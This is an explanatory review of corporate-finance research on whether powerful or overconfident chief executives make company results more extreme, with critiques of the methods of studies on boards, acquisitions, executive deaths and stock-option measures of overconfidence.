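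The researchers also found that a powerful board weakened the tendency of dominant chief executives towards extremes, as the averaging argument would predict if directors take part in decisions. More surprisingly, a powerful board also improved the odds that a dominant chief executive would have a big win and not a big loss. Averaging cannot easily explain this, because it makes both big wins and big losses less likely, but screening can. In the earlier example with equal numbers of sound and unsound proposals, 73 per cent of the projects that one reviewer approves are sound, compared with 88 per cent of those that two reviewers approve. A strong board may act as the second reviewer, letting most of the chief executive's good unusual ideas through and stopping more of the bad ones.

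The finding needs confirmation from a larger sample, because few of the 51 companies can have combined a dominant chief executive, a powerful board and an extreme result. The years studied include the boom in technology shares and the crash that followed, when computer companies had unusual opportunities to win or lose on a large scale. Success may also have helped create the favourable combination, for example if able directors prefer to join companies that are doing well.

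Reverse causation is a particular concern in this industry. *Are Dominant CEOs the Saviors of Troubled Firms?* (2017) examined US computer hardware and software companies that changed chief executive between 1994 and 2001, and found that companies with poor results were more likely than others to appoint a dominant one. Some of the big losses at companies with dominant chief executives may therefore have had causes that predated the chief executive. This would explain the big wins less easily, unless some of those companies were recovering from a very low point.

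### Competition and governance

Later studies used share volatility more directly as a measure of risk. Most found that it rises with the chief executive's power, though some found the opposite. According to a summary by Aldawsari and colleagues, Shahbaz Sheikh's 2019 study of companies other than banks found that those with powerful chief executives had higher total and idiosyncratic risk, but mainly where product markets were competitive and corporate governance was strong.

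Agency theory offers an explanation for why power leads to more risk under strong governance, even though governance is supposed to restrain chief executives. Demanding directors and determined competitors make it harder for a secure chief executive to enjoy a quiet life. A chief executive under this pressure can use power to respond boldly, while one in a sheltered company can use it to do very little.

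In an earlier study, Sheikh (2018) found a similar pattern for company value. He measured chief executive power with an index based on position, ownership and expertise. Firms with more powerful chief executives had a higher Tobin's Q relative to their industry, but only in highly competitive markets and only when governance was also strong. In less competitive markets, power had no effect on value. If both of Sheikh's results hold, the additional risk in competitive markets was, on average, worth taking for shareholders.

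Sheikh's results on risk are not fully consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that powerful boards made dominant chief executives less extreme, but the two studies measured different things. A company can have a volatile share price while following much the same strategy as its competitors, and good governance in general may have different effects from a board strong enough to overrule the chief executive.

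### The financial crisis and the pandemic

Aldawsari and colleagues looked beyond the United States, studying listed companies, including banks, in the G7 countries from 2006 to 2021. Their main analysis covered 12,836 company-years. They measured power by the CEO pay slice, which is the chief executive's share of the top five executives' combined pay, and risk by the volatility of daily share returns in each year.

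Companies whose chief executive had a larger pay slice had more volatile shares. This held when the researchers compared each year's risk with the previous year's power, and when they compared each company with itself over time. Adams and her co-authors could not usefully make the second comparison because their measures of power changed too slowly. Companies whose chief executive also chaired the board had more volatile shares too. Companies with more independent boards, which the researchers treated as a sign of a weak chief executive, had lower risk, but the difference was not statistically significant. The link between power and risk was weaker in companies with more women on the board.

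The paper overstates the size of the effect. It equates a 1 per cent rise in power with a rise of about 10 per cent in total risk, which would imply absurdly large differences between ordinary companies. The pay slice is measured as a fraction, so the estimate of 0.092 is the change in the logarithm of risk if the slice went from zero to 100 per cent. A rise of one percentage point therefore implies an increase of only about 0.09 per cent by the paper's measure of risk.

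Their comparison of companies with high and low pay slices is easier to interpret. They put the difference in risk at about 2.5 per cent, but this may be too low, because the averages they report make sense only if they added 0.1 to every volatility figure before taking logarithms. The difference would then be nearly 10 per cent of volatility for a company with a typical daily volatility of about 3.5 per cent, still much less than the difference Adams and colleagues found for founders.

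Aldawsari and colleagues also conclude that power affects mainly idiosyncratic risk. This is plausible, but their method exaggerates the pattern. They calculated systematic risk by subtracting idiosyncratic volatility from total volatility, when they should have subtracted the squares and taken the square root of the result. For the earlier example of a share with a total volatility of 30 per cent and an idiosyncratic volatility of 24 per cent, their method would give a systematic volatility of 6 per cent instead of 18.

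The researchers expected powerful chief executives to become more cautious in a crisis. They found no such change in the financial crisis, which they dated from 2007 to 2009. For the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, the results depended on the method. When they analysed all the years together, they found no significant difference in the effect of power during the pandemic. When they analysed the pandemic years separately, the estimated effect fell from 0.101 to 0.015, which was indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that powerful chief executives were less sure of themselves in the pandemic because it was unlike any crisis they had known, whereas a financial crisis was more familiar.

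The evidence that the effect fell in the pandemic is thin. The pandemic sample contained only 967 company-years, and an effect as large as in other years is well within the estimate's margin of error. The researchers also relied on a Chow test, which checks whether a regression gives different results in two periods. It showed a significant difference between the pandemic and other years, but it showed an even more significant one between the financial crisis and other years, and the researchers treated the effect of power as unchanged in that crisis. Even if the effect did fall in the pandemic, chief executives may not have become more cautious. Lockdowns and government rescues moved share prices so much that one person's decisions may have accounted for less of the movement.

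### What is different about founders

Among powerful chief executives, founders have the clearest link to variable results, but they differ from hired managers in more than power. Brahma and Economou note that founders are unlikely to lose their jobs and may see risk differently. They may also regard the company as their life's work, which could make them more careful with it or more willing to risk all of it on an idea. Some may be more confident than hired managers. Adams and her co-authors controlled for the chief executive's shareholding and tenure, but they could not separate founders' power from their character.

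The sole-insider measure helps separate the effect of power from that of personality, because it reflects whether other executives sit on the board. Its effect on errors in share returns was a quarter of the founder effect, so the effect of power alone may be closer to 5 per cent than to 20 per cent. But the effect could also be smaller because a hired chief executive who is the only insider on the board still has much less power than many founders.

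Research on founders' average results is generally favourable. Brahma and Economou cite studies by Fahlenbrach (2009) and by Adams and colleagues as evidence that founder-CEOs improve performance. In their summary, Fahlenbrach also found that powerful chief executives made more focused acquisitions, which earned higher returns. This suggests that a chief executive can be powerful without building an empire of unrelated businesses.

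Selection could inflate these averages much more than it distorts the findings on variability. Suppose that ten founders start companies of equal value, and that five of the companies triple in value while the other five become worthless. The average gain across all ten is 50 per cent, but a researcher who studies only companies that became large would find an average gain of 200 per cent.

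## How well does the link hold up?

Some studies find that companies with powerful chief executives have steadier results. One of the most detailed is about acquisitions, which are among the largest decisions a chief executive makes. In *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 3,180 deals announced by listed US companies outside the financial sector between 1996 and 2023. For each deal, they measured how far the buyer's share price moved over the five trading days around the announcement, beyond what the wider market would explain. Ignoring the direction of the move, as Adams and colleagues had done, they tested whether its size varied with the chief executive's power.

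Buyers whose chief executives were one standard deviation more powerful had share price gains that were 5.69 per cent smaller and losses that were 5.05 per cent smaller. These percentages are relative to the gain or loss itself, which averaged about 5 per cent of the share price, so a 5 per cent gain would shrink to about 4.7 per cent. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if one person's control made results more extreme.

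### Caution in acquisitions

Gong's team think powerful chief executives use their freedom to avoid embarrassment. Suppose two acquisitions each have an expected gain of $10 million, but one has a standard deviation of $20 million and the other $100 million. If the possible results follow a bell curve, the steadier deal has a 31 per cent chance of losing money and the riskier one 46 per cent. Shareholders with stakes in many companies would value the two equally. A chief executive who expects to be blamed for a visible failure would prefer the steadier deal, and a powerful one can act on that preference. The researchers call this hidden penalty on risk a "safety wedge". Their explanation resembles agency theory's argument that secure managers choose a quiet life, and it has the same weakness, since job security also protects managers who take big risks.

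They also borrow Sah and Stiglitz's idea of a hierarchy, treating the chief executive as an extra check that a deal must pass after it has met the board's standard. That describes a chief executive who vetoes other people's proposals. But chief executives usually propose large acquisitions themselves, and one who can override the board removes the board's check on the deal.

The raw figures show no clear pattern. Gong and colleagues scored power from 0 to 5, and the standard deviation of returns was 7.2 percentage points at a score of 0, 6.7 at scores of 3 and 4, and 7.7 at 5, although few deals had that score. The smaller moves appear only after the researchers adjust for the year, the industry and the traits of the company and the deal. They suggest that the raw figures may be misleading because they pool years in which average power differed.

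The same caution applies to the trend that prompted their study. They use kurtosis to measure how heavy the tails of a distribution are relative to its overall spread. The kurtosis of these returns rose from 4.3 before 2007 to 5.4 after 2016, while the average power score fell from 2.2 to 1.5. But many other things changed over those decades, and a comparison of chief executives in the same data shows the opposite of the pattern over time, with kurtosis of 4.3 at a power score of 1 and 6.1 at a score of 5.

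To test for causation, the researchers used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened supervision of US companies after a series of accounting scandals. If the law limited powerful chief executives' freedom to play safe, share-price moves should have grown at their companies relative to others. They did, by 1.55 percentage points, but this estimate comes from only 530 deals and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. When the researchers compared each year with 2002, the estimates for the three years after the law were between 2.6 and 3.7 points. The estimate for 2000, two years before the law, was already 2.8, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An unusual 2002 could therefore explain much of the apparent change. Gong and his co-authors say they still need a test with instrumental variables.

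They also report steadier profits after acquisitions, but they measured this by the absolute value of return on assets, which does not measure spread. A company that earns a steady 8 per cent scores higher than one that earns a steady 2 per cent. Their figures for share returns over three years are more informative. Returns were closer to the benchmark under powerful chief executives, though the difference was not significant for deals that investors had initially disliked.

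Even if powerful chief executives choose safer deals, their companies may not be safer overall, because they may also make more deals. Brahma and Economou describe a Canadian study in which chief executives with more relative power made more acquisitions. If a powerful chief executive makes three independent deals of similar size, each with 10 per cent less variance than usual, their total variance is 2.7 times that of one ordinary deal. If a weaker chief executive makes two ordinary deals, the total is only twice that of one.

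### Other contrary findings

Four other studies in Brahma and Economou's review complicate the link between power and risk: Chintrakarn and co-authors (2015), Zou and co-authors (2021), Haider and Fang (2018), and Tan and Liu (2016).

| Study | Country and years | Measure of power | Relation to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chintrakarn and co-authors | US, 1992–2012 | CEO pay slice | Changes direction; risk rises only at high levels of power |
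| Zou and co-authors | China, 2009–2014 | Six measures, including ownership, founder status and tenure | Higher with ownership and founder status, lower with long tenure |
| Haider and Fang | China, 2008–2013 | Index of ten items | Lower |
| Tan and Liu | Australia, 2004–2013 | Index of committee seats and board membership | Lower idiosyncratic volatility |

Pathan also found less risk at US banks with powerful chief executives.

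If the relation changes direction, as Chintrakarn's team found, studies can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose risk falls as the chief executive's share of top executives' pay rises to 40 per cent, and increases after that. A researcher studying companies mostly between 20 and 40 per cent will conclude that power reduces risk, while one studying companies between 40 and 60 per cent will conclude that power increases it. If both ranges are equally common, a straight line fitted to all the companies may show no relation.

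It is also plausible that the link changes as power increases. A moderately powerful chief executive may have enough say to refuse risky projects but still worry about dismissal, while one whose position is secure can take risks with less fear of losing the job. Estimates for the most powerful chief executives would therefore be the relevant ones for founders with voting control, although founders on token salaries would score low on pay slice.

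Zou and his co-authors divided power into formal and informal. In Brahma and Economou's summary, formal power raised risk and informal power lowered it. Founders and chief executives with large shareholdings ran riskier companies, while chief executives with long tenures ran safer ones. The founder result agrees with what Adams's team found in a very different country. These findings also cast doubt on indexes of power, because a long-serving founder scores highly on traits that may push risk in opposite directions.

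### Why the results differ

Brahma and Economou conclude that findings on the effects of chief executives' power are mixed. They list 13 studies in which power helps performance and eight in which it hurts, with one study on both lists. They say most papers on risk find that power increases it, and cite five. But not all five support a general link between power and risk. One concerns banks and another subprime lenders. Sheikh found the effect mainly where competition and governance were strong, and Chintrakarn's team found it only at high levels of power.

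In the fifth study, Timo Korkeamäki and colleagues examined whether Finnish chief executives who borrowed heavily in their private lives also ran companies that borrowed heavily. They did if they had served a long time or also chaired the board. This is what one would expect if power lets people follow their own inclinations. Debt levels could then differ more between companies without any change in the average. Many contrary findings concern average risk, so they do not directly refute the claim about differences between companies.

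Ozgen and colleagues identify four challenges for the field:

- Researchers do not define power clearly.
- They measure it in different ways and use different methods.
- They pay too little attention to how its meaning varies from country to country.
- They neglect the effects of changes in corporate governance.

A feature that counts as a sign of power in one study can count as the opposite in another. Gong's index gives a point for a large board because large boards are thought to supervise poorly, but in the averaging argument more directors bring more opinions and therefore steadier results. The index also omits shareholdings and founder status, although founder status was the measure most clearly linked to variability in Adams's study. Tan and Liu's index includes the proportion of executives on the board. If a high proportion raises the score, the index treats the presence of rival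 executives as a sign of power, whereas Adams and her co-authors treated their absence as one. Haider and Fang include age and gender. If older people take fewer risks for reasons unrelated to their influence, an index that treats age as power will make power appear to reduce risk-taking.

The results may also depend on which outcome a study measures. A five-day share-price move reflects how much an announcement surprised investors, but a year's volatility also reflects debt, products and the rest of the business. This may be why Gong's team found that the link with caution was twice as strong for deals made from 2008 to 2010, while Aldawsari and colleagues found no change in the effect of power on volatility during the financial crisis.

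What a chief executive can decide varies by industry and country. A chairman and chief executive of a US software company may answer mainly to dispersed shareholders, while the head of a Chinese state-owned company can dominate colleagues and still depend on officials for the job. Haider and Fang found that large shareholders changed the relation between power and risk, and that the change differed between state-owned and other companies. Brahma and Economou say that more than 70 per cent of studies on risk use US data, but only five of the 14 studies in their table do. National differences may therefore explain more of the disagreement between studies than they imply.

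The meaning of a measure can also change over time. A chief executive who also chaired the board probably faced less resistance when most directors were insiders than one who holds both roles today with a mostly independent board. Studies that pool several decades often treat the two as equally powerful.

Brahma and Economou also advise scepticism about the results of the many studies that do not deal with endogeneity. But one of the remedies they list, relating this year's risk to last year's power, does little when power barely changes. A company that combined the posts of chief executive and chair last year has usually combined them this year as well, so any hidden difference between it and other companies affects the comparison whichever year's power is used.

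Selective publication may add to the confusion. Suppose power has no effect on risk, and a researcher tests five measures of power against four measures of risk. If the 20 tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 per cent level. Either sign is easy to explain, because agency theory predicts caution, while the averaging argument and the psychology of power predict more extreme results. A null result is harder to publish. Published studies could therefore report strong effects in both directions even if the true effects were small. Neither review is a meta-analysis that pools effect sizes, so neither can show how much this has happened.

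### How much do chief executives matter?

If companies do much the same whoever runs them, a chief executive's power can hardly make their results more extreme. Researchers have tried to measure the importance of chief executives by variance decomposition, which divides up the differences in performance among their possible sources. They start with, say, the return on assets of many companies over many years, and describe each result as a sum:

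result = year + industry + company + chief executive + remainder

The year term captures booms and recessions, and the industry and company terms capture lasting differences between businesses. The chief executive term captures whether a company did better under one person than under another. The CEO effect is the share of the total variance that this term explains.

Even random results would produce a CEO effect. If a company's profits vary purely by luck over 20 years, and it has four chief executives in that time, its average profit will still differ from one chief executive to the next. When *k* chief executives share *N* years, the differences between them will appear to explain, on average, a fraction (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of the variation in the company's annual profits. In this example, that is 3/19, or about 16 per cent.

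Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the CEO effect in earlier studies could be chance, since it was hard to distinguish from random variation. His argument doesn't show that chief executives are unimportant, because in this kind of calculation a real effect can be the same size as one produced by chance.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza's method overstated the role of chance. They used a multilevel model, which accounts for how much averages over a few years vary by luck, and still found a CEO effect well above what chance would produce. To illustrate the correction, suppose luck gives a company's yearly profit rate a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, or a variance of 100. The average over a five-year term will then have a variance of 100/5, or 20, from luck alone. If the averages under different chief executives have a variance of 35, the remaining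 15 is the estimated variance of real differences between them, which is a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

Fitza defended his view in the same journal. One reason to doubt the correction is that good or bad luck often lasts several years. If demand for a product booms for four years and then fades, and most of the boom falls within one chief executive's term, a model that treats each year's luck as independent will count it as that person's effect. The correction also doesn't establish whether the chief executive caused the good years or a promising company attracted a good chief executive.

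Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari give a much lower estimate. According to a 2021 article in Board Agenda, they studied 3,692 chief executives at 2,103 companies around the world and attributed about 2 per cent of the variability in share returns to the chief executive. Global changes explained 11 per cent, national changes 4 per cent and industry changes 1 per cent. They also found that chief executives tend to do well in companies that are doing well and badly in those that are not.

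Two per cent of the variance is a larger effect than it sounds. If a company's yearly share return has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, 2 per cent of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 points, or about $570 million a year for a company worth $10 billion. Share returns can also understate a chief executive's effect. Once investors know that a chief executive is excellent, the share price reflects it, and the shares may earn only ordinary returns while the company does extraordinarily well.

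An average is weak evidence about the companies at issue here. If chief executives accounted for 11 per cent of the variance at one company in ten and 1 per cent at the rest, the average would be 2 per cent. Judging the effect of power requires knowing whether chief executives account for more of the variance where one person dominates, and an overall estimate doesn't show that.

### Managers who change firms

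Researchers try to separate a chief executive's effect from the company's by looking for natural experiments, which are events that change who is in charge, or how well that person can work, for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. Diamond (2026), in *Do CEOs actually matter*, lists deaths, illnesses, bereavements and moves to other companies. He adds that a chief executive makes more difference at a perfume company than at a public utility, and more in the United States than in Europe or Japan, which fits the idea of managerial discretion.

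Researchers can study managers who change companies to see whether their style follows them. If a manager's first company borrowed more than its competitors, and the second started to do the same after the manager arrived, the manager is a possible cause. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar used such moves in 2003 and found that managers had large effects on company policies and performance. But *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) reports that Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce could not replicate the result in a larger sample in 2013.

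Chief executives do not move between companies at random, because a board that has already decided to borrow and expand will look for someone with a record of doing so. The company would then change course when the new chief executive arrived, even if any competent candidate would have carried out the same plan. Managers who change firms may also differ from founders, who rarely leave to run another company.

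### Sudden deaths

A car crash or an unexpected heart attack removes a chief executive without a decision by the board. Jenter and colleagues searched news reports and company filings for chief executives of listed US companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They found 449, of whom 152 died without earlier signs of ill health. They excluded ten suicides because poor results might have contributed to them, and found no evidence that companies had been doing badly before the sudden deaths.

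Over four trading days around the announcement of a sudden death, share prices fell by an average of 1.02 per cent relative to the market, which was not statistically significant. But some companies' share prices moved much more. A tenth of the companies lost at least 13 per cent of their value and another tenth gained at least 11 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent each way in an ordinary period of the same length.

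Profits showed the same pattern. Average return on assets hardly changed, but the typical change, up or down, was 1.3 percentage points larger than normal. Investors' first reactions also helped predict which companies would fail over the next three years. The third with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

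These results help to explain why Fee, Hadlock and Pierce saw no unusual changes after 109 deaths, since they combined sudden deaths with those that followed an illness. When Jenter's team examined the foreseeable deaths separately, they also found no unusual changes in operating performance, perhaps because companies had time to prepare or because the illness had already affected them. In Denmark, Morten Bennedsen and colleagues found that profits and investment fell even when chief executives went into hospital and later returned, which suggests that their daily work matters, not just who holds the job.

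Founders' deaths provide the most relevant evidence on the effects of power. Share prices fell by an average of 5.9 per cent when founders under 59 died suddenly and rose by an average of 7.0 per cent when founders over 65 did. Changes in profits after founders' deaths also varied unusually widely. Jenter and his co-authors suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which magnifies the effects of both high and low ability. These results support the idea that a company controlled by one person depends more on that person's ability.

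However, the comparison measures only the difference between a chief executive and the expected successor, so an excellent chief executive with an equally good deputy would appear to make no difference. A founder's death also changes two things at once, because the successor is a different person and usually has less power. Half the companies in the sample had assets below $92 million, so many were far smaller than those in Adams's study.

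The two studies also define founders differently. Unlike Adams's team, Jenter's team excluded the heads of spun-off businesses, but they included 20 chief executives who had bought their companies.

In a study that Brahma and Economou summarise, James Combs and colleagues compared how share prices reacted to the deaths of powerful and weaker chief executives. After a powerful chief executive died, the share price rose if few directors were independent and fell if many were. Investors apparently expected powerful chief executives to add value when the board could supervise them and to destroy it when the board could not. The price changes do not show whether power had made the companies' results more variable.

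### What a credible test would need

A convincing test would examine what happens when the same chief executive gains or loses power. The timing check by Adams and colleagues came closest, but it relied on changes that boards may have made for their own reasons. The sudden death of a separate board chair or a strong deputy would provide a better test, because the chief executive would gain influence for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

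Researchers could then measure how far the company's results strayed from expectations before and after the death, and compare the change with that at similar companies where no such death occurred. They would need to follow the company for several years, since losing an able colleague is disruptive in itself. They could also check whether the deaths of senior people with little say over major decisions had the same effect. If so, disruption would explain the effect better than power.

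A law requiring companies to split the posts of chair and chief executive could provide a larger sample if some companies were exempt or had to comply later. The law would have to reduce the chief executive's power in practice, because a founder who controls the votes can give up the chair and still choose who takes it.

Whatever the source of the change, researchers would need to include companies that later failed and record decisions about debt, research and acquisitions as well as results. They should also choose their measures of power and risk before looking at the data, so that they cannot pick whichever combination gives a striking answer.

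The largest obstacle may be too few cases, because detecting a difference in spread takes far more data than most researchers have. If results follow a bell curve, a study needs about 240 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standard deviation that is 20 per cent larger, roughly the founder effect that Adams and her co-authors reported. For a difference of 5 per cent, closer to their estimate for sole insiders, it needs about 3,300 in each group. Share returns have more extreme values than a bell curve, which raises both numbers. Jenter and his co-authors found only 152 sudden deaths in 33 years of records.

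## What do overconfidence and hubris in a chief executive change?

Overconfident chief executives buy other companies more often than their peers, and investors think less of their deals. Their companies also have more volatile share prices, produce more patents and, on average, perform slightly better than others. The averaging argument doesn't predict these differences in average behaviour, because it implies only that one person's control makes results more extreme, whatever the person is like. Power determines how far a chief executive's opinions become the company's decisions, while overconfidence affects what those opinions are and how much the chief executive listens to others.

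The two can have similar effects. In the earlier model of five executives with unrelated errors, suppose the chief executive can weigh the five opinions as he or she likes. If the chief executive correctly believes that all five are equally good judges, each opinion gets a weight of 20 per cent and the decision has a variance of 0.20 *s*². If the chief executive wrongly believes that his or her own typical error is half the size of a colleague's, he or she will give his or her own opinion a weight of 50 per cent, which raises the variance to 0.31 *s*². If the chief executive believes it is a quarter of the size, that weight rises to 80 per cent and the variance to 0.65 *s*². In all three cases, the chief executive consults everyone and tries to reach the best decision. But overconfidence has this effect only if the chief executive has enough power to choose the weights.

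### Overconfidence, hubris and narcissism

Overconfidence is an error of judgement that can take two forms. Overconfident people may overestimate their own ability or prospects, for example by expecting a new factory to earn 15 per cent a year when 10 per cent is realistic. Or they may overestimate the accuracy of their knowledge, for example by correctly expecting 10 per cent but feeling sure that the result will be between 9 and 11 when it could easily be between 0 and 20. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey found this second error among finance executives. They asked the executives for a range that would contain the stock market's return with 80 per cent probability, and the return fell within the range only 36 per cent of the time.

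Most research on overconfidence in chief executives is about overestimating prospects. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) uses "overconfidence" to mean overestimating one's own abilities and the results they will produce. It distinguishes this from expecting too much of things outside one's control, such as economic growth.

Hubris is exaggerated self-confidence in a leader. Researchers usually attribute it to success, praise and power, so it can grow during a chief executive's time in office. Narcissism is a lasting personality trait that combines an inflated self-view with a need for admiration. A narcissistic chief executive might correctly judge that an acquisition has poor prospects and make it anyway, because a large deal attracts attention. Better forecasts could restrain an overconfident chief executive but would do little to restrain one who wants attention.

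High self-regard is not always a mistake. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘My way’?* (2022) describes a study by Christian Resick and colleagues of 106 chief executives of US manufacturing companies. The study looked at core self-evaluations, a positive but realistic view of one's own competence. The risks that high-scoring chief executives took depended on the market. They spent more on research and equipment, and borrowed more, where competition was intense and conditions were stable. They also moved further from their rivals' strategies in unstable conditions and stayed closer to them in stable ones. Resick suggests that confidence has become overconfidence when a chief executive starts to disregard feedback and pays less attention to the rest of the industry.

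### Judging character from outside

Few chief executives will take a personality test for researchers, so most measures rely on public traces of their behaviour.

| What researchers record | Trait they infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding valuable stock options for a long time | Overconfidence | Inside information, taxes, a taste for risk |
| Articles that call the chief executive confident or optimistic | Overconfidence | Good results, skilful publicity |
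| Profit forecasts that turn out too high | Overconfidence | Bad luck, pressure from investors |
| High recent share returns and praise in the press | Hubris | Real ability |
| Pay far above that of the second-best-paid executive | Hubris or narcissism | Power over the board, real ability |
| A large photograph in the annual report | Narcissism | A designer's choice |
| Frequent use of "I" and "me" in interviews | Narcissism | Habits of speech, the interviewer's questions |

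Researchers can easily confuse a chief executive's character with their power. The pay gap is used as a measure of narcissism, but Bebchuk's team used almost the same figures to measure power. If companies with a large pay gap have more extreme results, researchers will attribute them to whichever of the two they are studying, and it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

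Studies also interpret the same words differently. Resick's team gave several raters about 7,000 words on each chief executive, drawn from speeches, interviews and letters to shareholders, and asked them to rate the person on 11 adjectives. The team counted "confident" and "optimistic" among the signs of realistic self-regard, whereas Malmendier and Tate searched the press for the same two words as signs of overconfidence.

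### How the option measure works

The most influential measure of overconfidence comes from Malmendier and Tate, who infer chief executives' beliefs about their companies from how they handle their own money, including their stock options. A stock option is the right to buy one of the company's shares at a fixed price, called the exercise price, until a set date, often ten years away.

1. Options add to a chief executive's already heavy dependence on one company, and he or she cannot sell them to someone else.
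2. Once the share price has risen well above the exercise price, a cautious person should therefore exercise the options, sell the shares and spread the money among other investments.
3. Some chief executives keep the options anyway, even until the last year. They appear to expect the share price to keep rising.
4. If holding on usually makes them poorer than diversifying would have done, their expectations were probably too high.

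Suppose a chief executive has 100,000 options with an exercise price of $50 and the shares trade at $80. Exercising the options and selling the shares would bring in $3 million before tax. If the chief executive waits and the share price falls to $50, they would lose the whole $3 million, while a shareholder would lose 37.5 per cent of the value of their shares.

Researchers need a rule for deciding when a chief executive has held options too long. Malmendier and Tate use the label "Longholder" for a chief executive who ever kept an option into its final year when the share price at the start of that year was at least 40 per cent above the exercise price, or $70 or more in the example. The label covers the person's whole time in office, so it treats overconfidence as a fixed trait. A second version, "Post-Longholder", applies only after the person has first held an option that long. A third,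 "Holder 67", applies to chief executives who at least twice kept options with five years left to run after the share price had risen by 67 per cent or more.

Chief executives may also exercise options late because they know good news that investors do not, want to signal their company's quality, want to postpone tax, or enjoy risk. Malmendier and Tate argue against the main alternatives. Late exercisers typically lost money compared with diversifying, whereas good inside information should have made waiting profitable. Investors reacted worse to their acquisitions than to those of other chief executives, but should have welcomed them if late exercise was meant to signal quality. Late exercisers also favoured paying in cash and buying companies in unrelated businesses, which people who enjoy risk would have little reason to do.

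These answers work better for late exercisers as a group than for any individual. Late exercisers can lose money on average even if a third of them had sound inside information and were right to wait. The measure also does not detect anyone who has offset the risk privately, for instance through a contract with a bank that pays out if the shares fall. A chief executive may also hold options too long because he or she is bad at working out when to exercise them, and the same low ability, rather than overconfidence, might explain a poor acquisition.

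Another weakness of the option measure is that it can detect overconfidence only at companies whose shares have done well for at least part of the period. Studies of performance that use it are therefore likely to make overconfidence look more successful than it is. If two equally overconfident chief executives keep every option to the end, but one company's share price doubles and the other's halves, only the first chief executive can meet the 40 per cent rule, because the second's options are worthless.

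### Investment and acquisitions

In 2005 the same two economists used chief executives' personal portfolios to study investment. An overconfident chief executive overestimates the company's plans, and so wants to invest too much, but also thinks that investors undervalue the company. Suppose the shares trade at $40 and the chief executive believes they are worth $60. Issuing 2.5 million new shares would raise $100 million for a factory, but the chief executive would see it as selling $150 million worth of shares for $100 million.

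An overconfident chief executive would be expected to spend freely when the company has cash and hold back when it would have to raise money. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern among chief executives of very large US companies. Investment followed cash flow more closely under overconfident chief executives, particularly at companies that depended on issuing shares. When cash was short, an overconfident chief executive therefore sometimes invested less than a realistic one.

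The same reasoning applies to acquisitions. An overconfident chief executive overestimates the gains from a merger but dislikes the cost of financing it, so in theory he or she could make more deals overall or fewer. The theory predicts more deals only where the company has plenty of cash or can borrow safely. In their study of acquisitions, Malmendier and Tate followed 394 large US companies from 1980 to 1994 and counted deals worth at least 5 per cent of the buyer's value. The odds of making an acquisition were 65 per cent higher under an overconfident chief executive. If an ordinary chief executive has a 10 per cent chance of making one in a given year, an overconfident one would have a chance of about 15.5 per cent. The difference was largest where the buyer needed no outside money and the target was in a different line of business.

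Investors also reacted worse to acquisitions by overconfident chief executives. Over the three days around the announcement, these buyers' share prices fell by 0.90 per cent relative to their expected level, compared with 0.12 per cent for other buyers. For a company worth $5 billion, those are losses of $45 million and $6 million.

Additional deals can lower a chief executive's average gain while raising the total. If a realistic chief executive makes one deal that gains $100 million, and an overconfident one makes the same deal and another that gains $20 million, the overconfident one has a lower average but a higher total. But investors expected overconfident chief executives' deals to lose money on average, so making more of them would not have made up for the worse average. This estimate depends on investors' judgement in the first few days, and Malmendier and Tate acknowledge that announcement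 returns may not capture all the value a merger creates.

They repeated the analysis using press reports. For each chief executive, they counted the articles in five business publications that used words such as "confident" or "optimistic", and compared that count with the number that used words such as "cautious", "steady" or "frugal". The main results held, and the press measure agreed with the option measure more often than chance would predict. But while the average chief executive appeared in about nine articles a year, each kind of description appeared in fewer than one article every ten years. A single journalist's choice of adjective could therefore determine how the researchers classified someone.

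Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick had reached a similar conclusion about hubris in 1997, when they examined why some buyers paid such high premiums in 106 large acquisitions. The premium is the amount by which the price exceeds the target's market value before the bid. A buyer who pays $1.4 billion for a company worth $1 billion pays a 40 per cent premium and must find $400 million of improvements to break even. Hayward and Hambrick inferred hubris from the buyer's recent performance, recent press praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's pay compared with that of the next-best-paid executive. Premiums were higher where these signs were stronger. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more where hubris and premiums were high.

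Hayward and Hambrick also found that hubris was more strongly linked to premiums where the board was weak, meaning that it had many inside directors or the chief executive chaired it. This suggests that character and power reinforce each other. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company with excellent recent results may pay more for reasons other than hubris, such as having more cash.

Overconfidence and power can have quite different links with acquisitions. As noted earlier, Gong's team found that buyers with powerful chief executives had smaller share-price moves in both directions, which the researchers attributed to caution. Malmendier and Tate's overconfident chief executives were not cautious. Because a chief executive can have either trait without the other, a study that uses one as a proxy for the other may get the direction of the effect wrong.

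### Innovation and volatile shares

Overconfidence can lead a chief executive to make acquisitions that destroy a great deal of value, but it may help with research. Most research projects fail, so a chief executive who sees the odds accurately may hesitate to back the few that would succeed. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2010) studied US companies from 1993 to 2003, using both the option measure and the press measure. Companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share returns. They also spent more on innovation and obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

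Companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents and citations even with the same research spending, but only in innovative industries. The idea of managerial discretion would suggest this limit, since a chief executive's confidence about inventions can achieve little in a business with few opportunities to invent. Sales, return on assets and Tobin's Q were no lower under overconfident chief executives.

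A board that plans a bold research programme may look for a bold person to lead it, in which case the plan would explain both the appointment and the patents. In a summary of the published version, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) report that the link remained when they removed chief executives who had not been at their companies for long. They take this as a sign that selective hiring is not the main explanation. The check helps because a chief executive hired many years ago is less likely to have been chosen for the current programme, but it does not account for those who stayed for a long time because their early gambles succeeded.

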